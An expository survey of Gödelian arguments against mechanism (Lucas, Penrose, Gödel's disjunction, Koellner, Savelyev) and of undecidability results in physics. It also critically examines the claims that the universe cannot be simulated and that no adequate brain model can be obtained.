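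Lucas has no proof that he is consistent, so he can claim to know it only if good but fallible reasons are enough, and a machine could have those too. It might keep one list of statements it has proved and another of statements it accepts on the evidence, including its own consistency. Lucas's reply, first given to a similar suggestion by the logician Hartley Rogers, is that the machine must adopt its extra beliefs by some rule, so Gödel's construction applies to its whole output, beliefs included. This is correct, but the new Gödel sentence is true only if the whole output is consistent, which is much less obvious for a mixture of theorems and well-supported guesses than for the theorems alone.

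Lucas returned to the problem in a 1990 lecture. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argues that anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind ought to be able to guarantee that it is consistent, and Lucas can then take the mechanist's word for it. Alternatively, Lucas can ask whether the machine would ever affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If it wouldn't, it is consistent, so the sentence is true.

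But Lucas now relies on his opponent's guarantee that the machine is consistent. The machine can already prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, so it would reach the same conclusion if given the same guarantee. Lucas could object that a machine with an extra axiom is a different machine. That is true, but he too has learned something he had not worked out for himself. A mechanist may also claim only that the mind is some machine, without being able to say which one.

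In the same lecture, Lucas concedes that his argument does not work against someone who thinks minds are machines with a deeply hidden inconsistency. He says that such a person has given up on rational argument. This seems too harsh, because a mathematician who thinks there is a small chance of a contradiction in her axioms can still argue rationally, and most of her results would still hold if she had to repair the axioms.

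### Penrose and the knowably sound algorithm

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave two versions of it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The simpler one is about programs that never halt.

Suppose that mathematicians have some method, A, for establishing that programs run for ever. Given the program numbered q and an input n, A stops only if program q never halts on n, though it may fail to stop even then. As in the proof about the halting problem, one can build a program, numbered k, which on input k does exactly what A does when given program k and input k. If A stopped in this case, program k would halt on input k, but A stops only when the program it is given never halts. So A does not stop, and program k runs for ever on input k. Anyone who knows that A is sound can learn by this reasoning that program k never halts on input k, which A cannot establish.

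Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. In a reply to nine reviews of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) notes that none of the reviewers disputed this. They didn't need to, because mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

Penrose accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it far-fetched. An algorithm that captured human mathematical ability would have to deal correctly with questions far beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He finds it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand, which he believes is not computational. He adds that engineers who built a robot mathematician would know the procedures they used to build and train it, even if the finished robot was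 too complicated for anyone to follow. He argues that the robot could then use this knowledge to construct the formal system that captures its own abilities.

Penrose also holds that if our reasoning followed a formal system, we could see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since we would hardly rely on rules that we found dubious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, answers that the system might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any program of this kind into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain process itself, so there is no reason to expect anyone to see that they are valid, even if they are.

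Chalmers also considers that neuroscientists might discover the system by examining brains. Somebody might then have good evidence that the system was sound, and so that its Gödel sentence was true. Gödel's theorem would not rule this out, because the knowledge would have come through the senses and not from the system's own resources.

The logician Solomon Feferman was a more awkward critic for Penrose, because he too found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. Feferman's *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) lists a series of technical mistakes in Penrose's logic. Penrose accepted most of the corrections, and both men agreed that the mistakes do not affect his main argument. Feferman objects that this argument adds nothing to the case against computational models. Mathematicians find proofs through trial, insight and prior experience, not by checking every possible proof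 until they reach the right one. Feferman thinks this is reason enough to call mathematical thought unmechanical as people practise it, but Gödel's theorem does not show that no machine could reproduce the results.

Feferman also disputes Penrose's account of how people come to trust a formal system. Penrose thinks they do so by grasping what its axioms are about and seeing that they are true. Feferman points out that logicians often reach the same confidence without direct insight into infinite sets, by showing that a powerful system is consistent if a weaker and more trustworthy one is.

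### "Suppose I am F"

Penrose complained that nearly all his reviewers had ignored the book's new argument. Chalmers, the exception, thought it much better than Penrose's other arguments. The new argument is meant to apply to a mathematician who does not know which formal system captures her reasoning, or whether any does. Here, "she is F" means that F proves exactly the statements that she could, in principle, prove.

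1. Suppose that she is F.
2. Her methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
3. Let E be F with one more axiom, "I am F". On the supposition this axiom is true, so E is sound as well.
4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of E is true, and E cannot prove it.
5. She has now proved the conditional "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of E is true". If she is F, then F proves this conditional too.
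6. E contains everything in F along with the axiom "I am F", so E proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4, so she is not F.

The mathematician never has to check that F is sound, because its soundness follows from her own. The reasoning therefore avoids the objection that defeated Lucas's argument, and it applies to any system anyone might propose.

Chalmers concluded that the mistake is in step 2, where the mathematician assumes her own soundness. His argument, which he owed largely to the computer scientist Daryl McCullough, concerns a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic. Whenever she can assert something, she can also assert that she believes it, and she knows this about herself. She also knows that she draws simple logical consequences from her beliefs, and she asserts that she believes no contradictions.

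Gödel's construction gives a sentence, S, that is true if and only if the reasoner does not believe S. She can reason as follows. "If I believed S, I would believe that I believed it. I would also believe that I didn't, because that follows from S. But I believe no contradictions, so I don't believe S. Therefore S is true." She has now asserted S, so she can also assert that she believes it, which contradicts her earlier conclusion that she doesn't.

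A mathematician's absolute certainty that she is sound is enough to produce a contradiction, even if we don't assume that she is a machine or that any formal system F captures her reasoning. Chalmers infers that Penrose blames the wrong assumption. The contradiction in Penrose's argument does not show that the mathematician is not F, because she may be sound but unable to be absolutely certain of it.

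Penrose replies that beliefs of this kind cause trouble only if their subject matter is unlimited. If the reasoner makes official assertions only about whether particular programs run for ever, she can trust all of them without contradiction, because the troublesome sentence S is about her beliefs and so she may not officially assert it. He gives the example of an imaginary reasoner who asserts that a program never halts exactly when this is true, and who can believe without contradiction that all her assertions are correct. He thinks his argument needs only this restricted version.

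The example does show that some reasoners can consistently trust themselves, but it is less clear that his argument survives the restriction. The restriction applies to what the mathematician announces, but to reach her announcement she has to reason about what she can prove, about whether those things are true and about being F. Nobody can check that such reasoning is valid until someone writes down rules for it, and logicians who have tried to do so have run into difficulties.

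Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to rely on a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to sentences about truth. If so, his premises are inconsistent, much as "this sentence is false" is paradoxical. The usual ways of limiting the notion either make the reasoning invalid or require further assumptions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, proves that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He constructs a reasonable theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, but considers that argument intuitively implausible. Nobody has turned Penrose's argument into a convincing proof.

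### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion about minds from his theorems than Lucas or Penrose did. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture, which Koellner quotes, he distinguished the true mathematical statements from those the human mind could ever prove. The incompleteness theorems show directly that no formal system with correct axioms proves all the truths. It takes another step to draw a conclusion about what the human mind could prove.

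Suppose some machine produces exactly the statements that the mind can prove, and all of them are true. By the first theorem, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the machine does not produce. The mind can't prove it either, since the machine produces everything the mind can prove. Nor can the mind prove its negation, which is false, since the mind proves only true statements. So there is a mathematical question that the mind could never answer by proof.

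Gödel therefore concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems are absolutely unsolvable for it. These would include problems about whether a particular equation has solutions in whole numbers. He allowed that both could be true. He called this either-or claim a "mathematically established fact".

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded their conversations, Gödel hoped that a proof would become possible once somebody resolved the paradoxes about notions that apply to themselves, such as truth.

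Gödel thought both possibilities counted against materialism. He said the brain "to all appearances is a finite machine", made up of neurons and their connections, so if the mind surpasses every such machine, it cannot simply be the working of the brain. If instead there are unsolvable problems, he argued, mathematics cannot be purely a human creation, because creators know everything about what they create. The second inference looks weak. People invented chess, and its rules settle the outcome of every position under perfect play, but nobody knows most of those outcomes.

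Gödel and Penrose both held that no machine can match the mind, but they disagreed about the brain. Gödel assumed that the brain is a machine and concluded that the mind is more than the brain. Penrose assumed that the mind is the activity of the brain, concluded that the brain is not a machine, and so looked for uncomputable physics in it.

### Being a machine without knowing which

In his lecture, Gödel also explained how the mind could be a machine. There might be a finite rule that produces everything the mind can prove, but the mind could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a similar point against Lucas in 1967, suggesting that each of us may be a Turing machine but unable to find out which one.

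The mathematician William Reinhardt made this possibility precise in the 1980s. Koellner sets out a formal system, called EAT, that covers arithmetic, truth and what an idealised mathematician can prove. Under its generous rules, the mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic and whatever follows from things she knows, everything she knows is true, and whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it. Gödel's disjunction is provable in EAT, so he was right that it is an established fact, at least for anyone who accepts these rules.

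Reinhardt showed that, in EAT, the mathematician cannot know of any particular machine that it is her equal. He also showed that EAT is consistent with the claim that some machine is in fact her equal. The assumptions of EAT alone therefore cannot prove that she surpasses every machine.

Reinhardt conjectured something stronger, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. One can consistently add the claim that the mathematician *knows* that some machine is her equal. She could be certain that she is a machine without being able to tell which, just as a detective can know that one of the guests is the thief without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused these two kinds of knowledge, and mistook a correct argument against knowing which machine one is for an argument against being one.

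These results show only that a refutation would need assumptions beyond those in EAT, not that anyone is a machine. Koellner can't find any such assumptions in Lucas's arguments or Penrose's earlier work.

Penrose's "suppose I am F" argument goes beyond EAT because it applies truth and provability to sentences about themselves. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, builds a stronger system, DTK, which allows such sentences. Gödel's disjunction is still provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. DTK neither proves nor refutes that the mind surpasses every machine, and the same is true of the claim that some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Stronger rules for what the mathematician can prove do not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not help. This counts against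 Gödel's hope that a better understanding of the paradoxes would settle the matter.

### The idealised mind

All of this is about an idealised mathematician who is very unlike any real person. In EAT she knows every truth of elementary logic, though most are too long for anyone to read and some have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She also never makes a mistake, forgets or dies.

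Some idealisation is reasonable. When people say that a pocket calculator can add, they ignore flat batteries and sums too long for the display. Lucas made a similar point to philosophers who noted that a person produces only a finite number of statements in a lifetime. He replied that the question is what a mind could do, not what it has done. But it is harder to say what a person would do with more memory and an endless life than what a calculator would do with more memory. The calculator has a definite design, whereas nobody knows whether a mathematician who lived for a billion years would keep finding correct new axioms, run out of ideas or go mad. Koellner grants the idealisation for the sake of argument but is sceptical of the terms of the debate.

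The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes with approval, raised a related worry about Gödel's disjunction. He thought it was not obvious what it means for a human mind to be a finite machine. Even if a Turing machine can represent a mind's ability to prove theorems, that leaves open how the machine represents it.

The argument fits real mathematicians poorly because they make mistakes, sometimes without noticing for years. Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe published an incorrect proof of the four-colour theorem. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors. He says they aim at an ideal standard of proof and can normally tell, given enough time, whether they have met it. He asks how they could come so close to a standard that is beyond computation if they were computational themselves.

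Ordinary programs can do something similar if they can withdraw earlier assertions. *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev 2022) studies machines of this kind. For example, a program can go through all equations in whole numbers, asserting that each has no solution, while it searches for solutions to all of them. When it finds one, it withdraws the corresponding assertion. The assertions that it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no program that cannot withdraw assertions can list exactly the equations without solutions. However, nobody can always tell which of the current assertions will last.

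The program shows that a computable process can approach an uncomputable standard by correcting its mistakes, although mathematicians don't work like this, since they try to prove things before they assert them. This matters for Gödel's disjunction. Savelyev considers everything that humanity would assert about arithmetic in the limit, if it went on forever and kept correcting itself. Even if all the physical processes involved were computable, there might be no Turing machine that could list the result. So if no formal system matched humanity's final mathematics, that would not show that anything uncomputable happens in a brain.

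Savelyev also proves that a reasoner cannot escape incompleteness by correcting itself. He extends both of Gödel's theorems to systems that result from such corrections, and derives a new disjunction about humanity's final output, assuming that it includes Peano arithmetic. Either no self-correcting machine could produce that output, or the output makes the error of asserting that a number with some checkable property exists while rejecting every individual number, or there is a specific true statement of arithmetic that humanity will never prove.

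### Mathematics by machines

Lucas and Penrose wrote when machines did little original mathematics, and it was natural to connect this weakness with Gödel's theorem. Lucas expected machines to reproduce, and even surpass, any particular piece of human thinking. Penrose was more pessimistic. He did not believe a computer-controlled robot could keep up an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation, and he expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that had no genuine understanding.

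This prediction has not held up well. In the September post *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) says that current AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks with clear standards of success, and can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people can. He adds that nobody had to build in special machinery for self-reference, because the systems learned to talk about themselves through the same training that taught them to talk about everything else. He thinks this counts equally against Penrose and Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers to expect that self-reference would be the key to artificial intelligence.

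Theorem proving has an unusually clear standard of success, because a program can check every step of a finished proof. Aaronson thinks the success of these systems vindicates the old idea that intelligence is largely prediction. Prediction is very different from listing every possible proof in order. Feferman rightly thought this picture of machine reasoning was unlike how mathematicians work.

Machines' success at proving theorems does not refute Lucas's conclusion, because a proof that a program can check is a derivation in a formal system, and he never denied that machines could produce those. No list of human achievements could establish his conclusion either, because for any finite list of theorems, some program prints it. The dispute is about what minds and machines could do without limit, and the record of what either has done is always finite.

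Penrose could also say that the new systems find proofs without understanding them, since he holds that understanding requires consciousness. Aaronson regards consciousness as deeply mysterious, and allows that Penrose might be right that it depends on exotic physics in the brain. But this defence would weaken Penrose's own argument, because he inferred from what mathematicians can prove that understanding is not computational. The more theorems machines prove without understanding, the less anyone can infer about understanding from the ability to prove theorems.

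## Undecidable questions in physics and the claim that the universe cannot be simulated

Lucas and Penrose based their case on what mathematicians can prove, while a more recent argument starts from physics. Undecidable questions arise in models of bouncing particles and of materials, and in 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, with two colleagues, concluded that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. If they were right, physical law would not be computable, and the case for simulating a brain would lose its most important premise.

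### A particle that works as a computer

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gave one of the simplest examples of undecidability in physics: a single particle bouncing between fixed mirrors so that its path carries out the steps of a Turing machine.

The particle keeps crossing the same flat square, and the point where it crosses represents the machine's tape. In a simplified version with binary digits, the scanned symbol and the symbols to its right are the digits of the horizontal coordinate, x. The symbols to its left, starting with the nearest, are the digits of the vertical coordinate, y. Suppose the scanned symbol is 1, followed by 0, 1 and 1, the symbols to the left are 0 and then 1, and the rest of the tape holds 0s. Then x is 0.1011 in binary, or 11/16, and y is 0.01, or 1/4. When the head moves one place to the right, the first digit of x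 becomes the first digit of y. Now x is 0.011, or 3/8, and y is 0.101, or 5/8.

This move doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones. Pairs of parabolic mirrors can do that, much as two lenses widen or narrow a beam of light. Moore also coded the machine's internal state into the leading digits, so the next instruction depends only on which part of the square the particle crosses. Each part has its own mirrors, finitely many in total, which change the leading digits, shift the rest and send the particle back to the square for the next step.

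One part of the square represents the machine having halted, so asking whether a particle from a given starting point ever reaches that part is equivalent to the halting problem. If the mirrors reproduce a universal machine, no program can answer correctly for every starting point, even if all the starting points are exact fractions such as 11/16. No program can decide in every case whether the path eventually repeats, either.

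Moore stressed that this is different from chaos, where prediction fails because small errors in the starting point grow. In his standard example of chaos, each step only shifts the digits of the starting point, so anyone who had all the digits could answer long-term questions by looking them up. With the mirrors, exact knowledge of the starting point is not enough, and the best general method is to follow the particle.

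Given the particle's exact starting point, a program can calculate where it crosses the square for the tenth or the billionth time. Moore's system is therefore consistent with the bold physical thesis, though it is a counterexample to the super-bold thesis if idealised systems count.

The system is highly idealised. The particle is a point, the mirrors are perfect, and the particle's position needs as many digits as the tape has symbols. In a square one metre wide, 33 binary digits locate the particle to within about the width of an atom, so a real version could store only a few dozen tape cells on each side of the head.

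Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that one particle moving on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. Moore had suspected that motion with fewer dimensions might be too simple for this. Their walls need infinitely many ripples, so they assume infinite detail in the table as well as in the particle's position. They also require that a program can compute the exact starting point for each input. Otherwise, someone could hide the answers to the halting problem in the starting point, and the motion wouldn't be doing the computing.

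### The spectral gap

A particle bouncing off perfect mirrors is a toy model, but the best-known undecidable question in physics concerns a property that physicists calculate, or try to calculate, for real materials.

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest possible energy, called the ground-state energy, and its next energy level. Physicists want to know what happens to a material's gap as the sample grows without limit. If the gap stays above some fixed amount, the material is gapped, and a small enough disturbance leaves it in its ground state. In a gapless material, the energy levels crowd together just above the lowest one, so arbitrarily small amounts of energy can excite it. Whether a material is gapped affects how it changes phase and how strongly its distant parts are correlated.

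In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no program can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles and determine in every case whether the material is gapped. The proof took three years and 144 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025). It uses an imaginary material, a flat grid of particles, that is gapped if a given program halts and gapless if it doesn't. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) breaks the construction into four stages.

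1. The ground state of a row of particles records a whole computation. A quantum state can combine many configurations, and this one combines the machine's configuration at the start, after one step, after two steps and so on. The forces add energy to any combination that breaks the machine's rules. The program's input is written in the digits of a quantity that fixes one of the forces, and the machine begins by reading it.
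2. A further force adds energy to the halting configuration. If the program halts, the lowest energy of the row goes up, but only by an amount proportional to 1/T², where T is the number of steps. For a million steps that is about a trillionth of a unit.
3. The particles also carry a tiling pattern that never repeats exactly and contains squares of ever larger sizes, with every size recurring all over the grid. Each square runs its own copy of the computation. If the program halts, all the squares large enough for it to finish add their small amounts, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows.
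4. Every particle also has an idle state. The grid with all particles idle has energy zero and a gap. The computing particles have a gapless system attached to them. If the program halts, computing becomes too expensive, the idle grid is the ground state, and the material is gapped. If the program never halts, the computing particles provide the ground state, and the material is gapless.

The theorem is about the whole family of materials, so someone might still calculate the gap of a particular one, such as copper. Naoto Shiraishi, who proved a similar result about whether heat spreads evenly through a material, told Quanta Magazine, "If you think too generally, you will fail."

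But incompleteness does apply to individual materials, for the same reason it applies to individual programs in the halting problem. For each sound formal system, there is a material with a finite and exact description that the system can prove neither gapped nor gapless.

The result applies only to an infinite grid, since a program can calculate the gap of any finite one. It also requires the forces to have exactly the specified strengths, and the particles and forces are unlike anything in nature. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2024), in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians*, acknowledge that such models are often convoluted. They showed that the question stays undecidable for a somewhat more natural family, in which the forces look the same after a quarter turn of the grid, although these forces act on four particles at a time.

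### Bounds from one side, and a fragile construction

Two results from 2026 show more clearly what undecidability does and doesn't prevent.

Physicists usually estimate a gap by calculating it for small samples and extrapolating. This can mislead them, because a model may look gapped at every size they have tried but be gapless at a larger one. Simulations of the kagome antiferromagnet, a much-studied magnet, pointed to a gap in 2011 and to no gap in 2017, and the question is still open. Finite samples can also have low-energy excitations that exist only at their boundaries, which makes the gap harder to estimate.

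Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, avoid edges by defining the gap for the infinite material, as the least energy needed to create a local disturbance. Their program computes upper bounds on this gap. Given a proposed gap and a finite region of the material, it checks whether any set of average measurement results on that region is consistent with a gap of that size. If none is, the true gap is smaller. Larger regions and more thorough checks give tighter bounds, which converge to the true value. For the kagome magnet, the program gives an upper bound of 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours, whereas a simple earlier estimate gave 1.33.

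No program can do the same from below. The proof uses a chain in which each particle is of type A or type B, and each border between the types adds 2 units of energy. An island of B particles in a chain of As has two borders, so it adds 4. The B particles run a program. If it never halts, the internal energy of an island is never below zero, so the chain of As is a ground state and any disturbance adds at least 4. If it halts, a long enough island has an internal energy below −4, which more than cancels the energy of its borders. No ground state can then contain any As, and the Bs have an extra interaction that makes the chain gapless.

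If a program could produce lower bounds that rise towards the true gap, then for any computation that never halts, one of these bounds would eventually exceed zero, proving that it never halts. Running this test alongside the computation would always determine whether it halts, which would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no program can calculate how far a given upper bound is from the true gap.

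Castilla-Castellano and Lucia found in July 2026 that undecidability in one dimension is very fragile. They examined a chain that Lucia had designed with Johannes Bausch, Cubitt and Pérez-García in 2020. Its ground state consists of segments separated by markers. Each marker adds very slightly less energy than its segment saves. For a segment of ten particles, the net saving is less than 10^−308 of a unit. When the program halts, segments just long enough for it to finish keep their saving, which makes the chain gapless.

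Adding any extra energy to every marker, however small, makes the question decidable. Beyond a certain segment length, the energy saved is less than the energy added, so a program that needs a longer segment to halt has the same effect as one that never halts. A computer can check all the shorter lengths. Xu and colleagues report that tiny changes also affect their own chain, and that nobody knows whether any family stays undecidable under such changes. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think the two-dimensional model may withstand them better, because its amplification depends on a rigid tiling pattern rather than an exact cancellation.

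No laboratory can set a force to 308 decimal places, so the known undecidability in one dimension is a property of exact equations that no material sample would satisfy exactly.

### Undecidable spacetime

Mir, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence*, extend the undecidability of the spectral gap to gravity. This correspondence is a conjectured equivalence between a theory of gravity in anti-de Sitter space, which has constant negative curvature, and a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. Through a series of approximations, they turn the 2015 material into a boundary theory in which a certain mass is positive if the program halts and zero if it doesn't. The two cases correspond to different shapes of spacetime, so no program can always determine which shape results.

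This result rests on many more assumptions than the spectral gap theorem does. It requires an infinite system, a boundary theory with a very large number of strongly interacting fields, and classical gravity. The derivation also covers only materials in which space and time are related at large scales as they are in relativity, and a grid full of tiles and embedded computers may not be one of them. Our universe is also not an anti-de Sitter space.

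Mir and colleagues suggest extending the idea to theories that physicists understand better. In those theories, however, the halting problem would only select the value of an adjustable constant. Any theory with an adjustable constant has undecidable questions if somebody sets the constant according to whether a program halts, so the extension would reveal little about gravity.

All these results depend on something infinite, and physicists disagree about how much that matters. Sabine Hossenfelder, in *Unpredictability, Undecidability, and Uncomputability* (2020), holds that nothing real is infinite, so the theorems apply to the theories physicists use and not to nature itself. Moore told Quanta Magazine that it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Climate scientists, for instance, treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because they cannot track its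 molecules. Both can be right, because infinite models are indispensable for understanding finite things, but a question that is undecidable in the model may be decidable for the thing itself.

### The argument that the universe is not a simulation

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from such results, that the universe cannot be simulated.

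1. A final theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system. It would have axioms that a program could list, it would be consistent, and it would be able to express arithmetic. Space and time would emerge from calculations within it.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, some true statements in the theory's language have no proof in it. These include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole.
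3. By Tarski's theorem, the theory cannot define truth for its own statements. By Chaitin's theorem, it cannot settle any statement above a certain complexity.
4. A complete theory therefore needs an addition, a truth predicate T. Its axioms specify which statements are true, and no program can list them all.
5. Undecidable questions such as the spectral gap are evidence that T is part of nature. The Lucas–Penrose argument shows that non-algorithmic understanding can reach truths that formal proof cannot.
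6. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it can reproduce at most the theory without T. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

Step 2 conflates two meanings of "complete". Physicists would call a theory complete if it covered every kind of physical process. In logic, a theory is complete if it proves or disproves every sentence in its language, even those about enormous numbers that correspond to nothing anyone could observe. Gödel's theorem rules out logical completeness for a system like the one in step 1, but it does not follow that the unprovable sentences describe black holes.

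Physicists also do not expect to derive the state of a particular object from their axioms. Newton's laws do not entail that the Earth has one moon. Astronomers observe such facts and feed them into the equations. Hossenfelder suggests treating unprovable statements the same way, by measuring the answer and adding it as an axiom. This works for any fact that a measurement can settle, but a measurement could show only that Moore's particle had entered the halting region, not that it never would. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) argues that Gödel's result rules out a complete formalisation of all mathematics but still lets physicists axiomatise individual theories, because they can choose axioms that yield the theorems they need.

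### Tarski's theorem and Chaitin's theorem

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic applies to exactly the numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic. The proof resembles Gödel's. If there were such a formula, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not apply to the sentence's own number. That sentence would be true exactly when it is not true. Gödel showed that there is a formula for provability, so provability and truth must differ.

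Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2024), in *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything*, had already argued that defining truth calls for something non-algorithmic. But Tarski's theorem only limits a language's ability to define its own truth. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, and it is an ordinary formal system whose axioms a program can list. It does not prove every truth of arithmetic, but defining truth requires only a richer language.

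The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By Chaitin's theorem, every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a number L such that the system cannot prove any particular string to have complexity greater than L. All but finitely many strings do have complexity greater than L, so there are infinitely many such truths that the system cannot prove.

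To see why, suppose a program lists the system's proofs one after another until it finds a proof that some string has complexity above L, then prints that string. Suppose also that the part of the program that doesn't depend on L takes 10,000 bits, and that L is 20,000, which takes another 15 bits to write down. If the program ever found such a proof, a program of 10,015 bits would have printed a string that supposedly no program of up to 20,000 bits can print. The system could verify this by following the program's run, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore has no such proof.

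In Faizal and colleagues' version of the theorem, every *sentence* whose own complexity exceeds a certain bound is undecidable in the system. That is false. Let n be a random number with a million digits. The sentence n + 0 = n is about as complex as n, because anyone who has the sentence can read off n. Yet Robinson arithmetic proves it in one step from the axiom x + 0 = x. For any higher bound, a longer random number gives a counterexample.

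The mistake matters because they use the theorem to argue that a black hole's microscopic state may be impossible to derive algorithmically. The correct theorem does not support this. It implies that a system may be unable to prove that a long description of the state has no shorter equivalent, but it does not prevent a program from computing or printing the description.

### Running a rule and proving things about it

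The conclusion about simulation would not follow even if every step about formal systems were correct. Conway's Game of Life is the clearest illustration, and Redden (2025) uses it in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short reply to Faizal and colleagues. A commenter makes the same objection in Denkenberger's forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025).

Each cell of the grid has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. If three live cells are in a row with no other live cells around, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, and the end cells have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row has become a column, and at the next step it turns back into a row.

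Some Life patterns work as Turing machines, so no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. The argument of Faizal and colleagues therefore applies to Life as well. A consistent formal system that contains arithmetic and Life's rules, and whose axioms a program can list, can't prove every truth about Life. In particular, some pattern never settles down, but the system can't prove that it doesn't. Any laptop can run Life, yet by the reasoning in step 6, no computer could reproduce it completely.

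A simulation does not leave out unprovable truths. If a pattern never settles down, it never settles down on the laptop either, whether or not anybody can prove it. The program counts neighbours at each step, and the count does not depend on how the pattern will end. Similarly, the position of Moore's particle after the next bounce depends on its current position, not on the answer to the undecidable question.

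A material's spectral gap affects how it behaves in a laboratory, so a defender might reply that this case is different. But an experimenter always has a finite sample, and a program can in principle calculate how that sample responds to a disturbance of any given strength. This calculation does not require determining whether the gap would survive in an infinitely large sample.

As Redden notes, undecidability would block simulation only if some physical process's next state depended on the answer to an undecidable question. The imaginary lamp whose flashes show which programs halt would be such a process. Faizal and colleagues give no example from nature. Redden goes too far in the other direction by using the Church–Turing thesis to explain why nobody has shown that such a process is physically possible. The thesis does not settle which physical processes are possible.

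The forum thread quotes a list that includes other gaps in the argument. One is the assumption that a computer simulating our universe would be subject to the universe's axioms, but a statement that cannot be proved in one system may be easy to prove in another.

Given the Game of Life objection, the argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5, where Faizal and colleagues add T to the theory and declare it part of nature. They stipulate that no program can list T's axioms, so their claim that no program can reproduce a universe containing T nearly restates that assumption. Their main independent reason for thinking that non-algorithmic understanding exists is the Lucas–Penrose argument, which they take as established although most philosophers and logicians reject it.

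In their 2024 paper, Faizal, Shabir and Khan tried to defend this premise. They accepted that human thought might be inconsistent, a standard objection to Lucas, but replied that the universe cannot be, so the objection does not apply to a theory of the universe. If they are right about this, the theory's Gödel sentence is true. But it can be true without anything, human or otherwise, having recognised its truth by non-algorithmic means, just as a Life pattern can go on forever without anybody noticing.

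Faizal and colleagues do not appear to have answered the Game of Life objection in print. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, defends their paper in the journal that published it, but doesn't discuss the objection. Khan, a co-author of the 2024 paper, recommends describing non-algorithmic understanding as intrinsic to nature, with human minds as local instances of it. This makes the proposal less centred on people, but it also weakens the evidence for it, because the Lucas–Penrose argument, even if it worked, would apply only to what human mathematicians can do. Extending it to the laws that govern everything else would require a separate argument.

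## The claim that an adequate model of a brain can never be obtained

Even if physical law is computable and a program that simulates a brain exists, somebody still has to find that program. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think nobody ever will. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025; 1st ed., 2022) that mathematics rules out a machine with human-level general intelligence, and they answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

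Both men are materialists. They claim that a simulator needs the right equations, the right parameters (constants such as the strength of each connection) and the starting state, and that nobody can obtain these for a brain. A full physical description would cover about 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They do not say that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

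Landgrebe and Smith contrast brains with what they call logic systems, such as simple machines, whose behaviour follows from explicit equations. They class brains as complex systems, which gain and lose parts and whose parts change their functions. Outside energy keeps such a system away from equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences grow. They accept that science has useful partial models of complex systems, including language models, which mostly get syntax right, but they deny that any model can capture a complex system's total behaviour.

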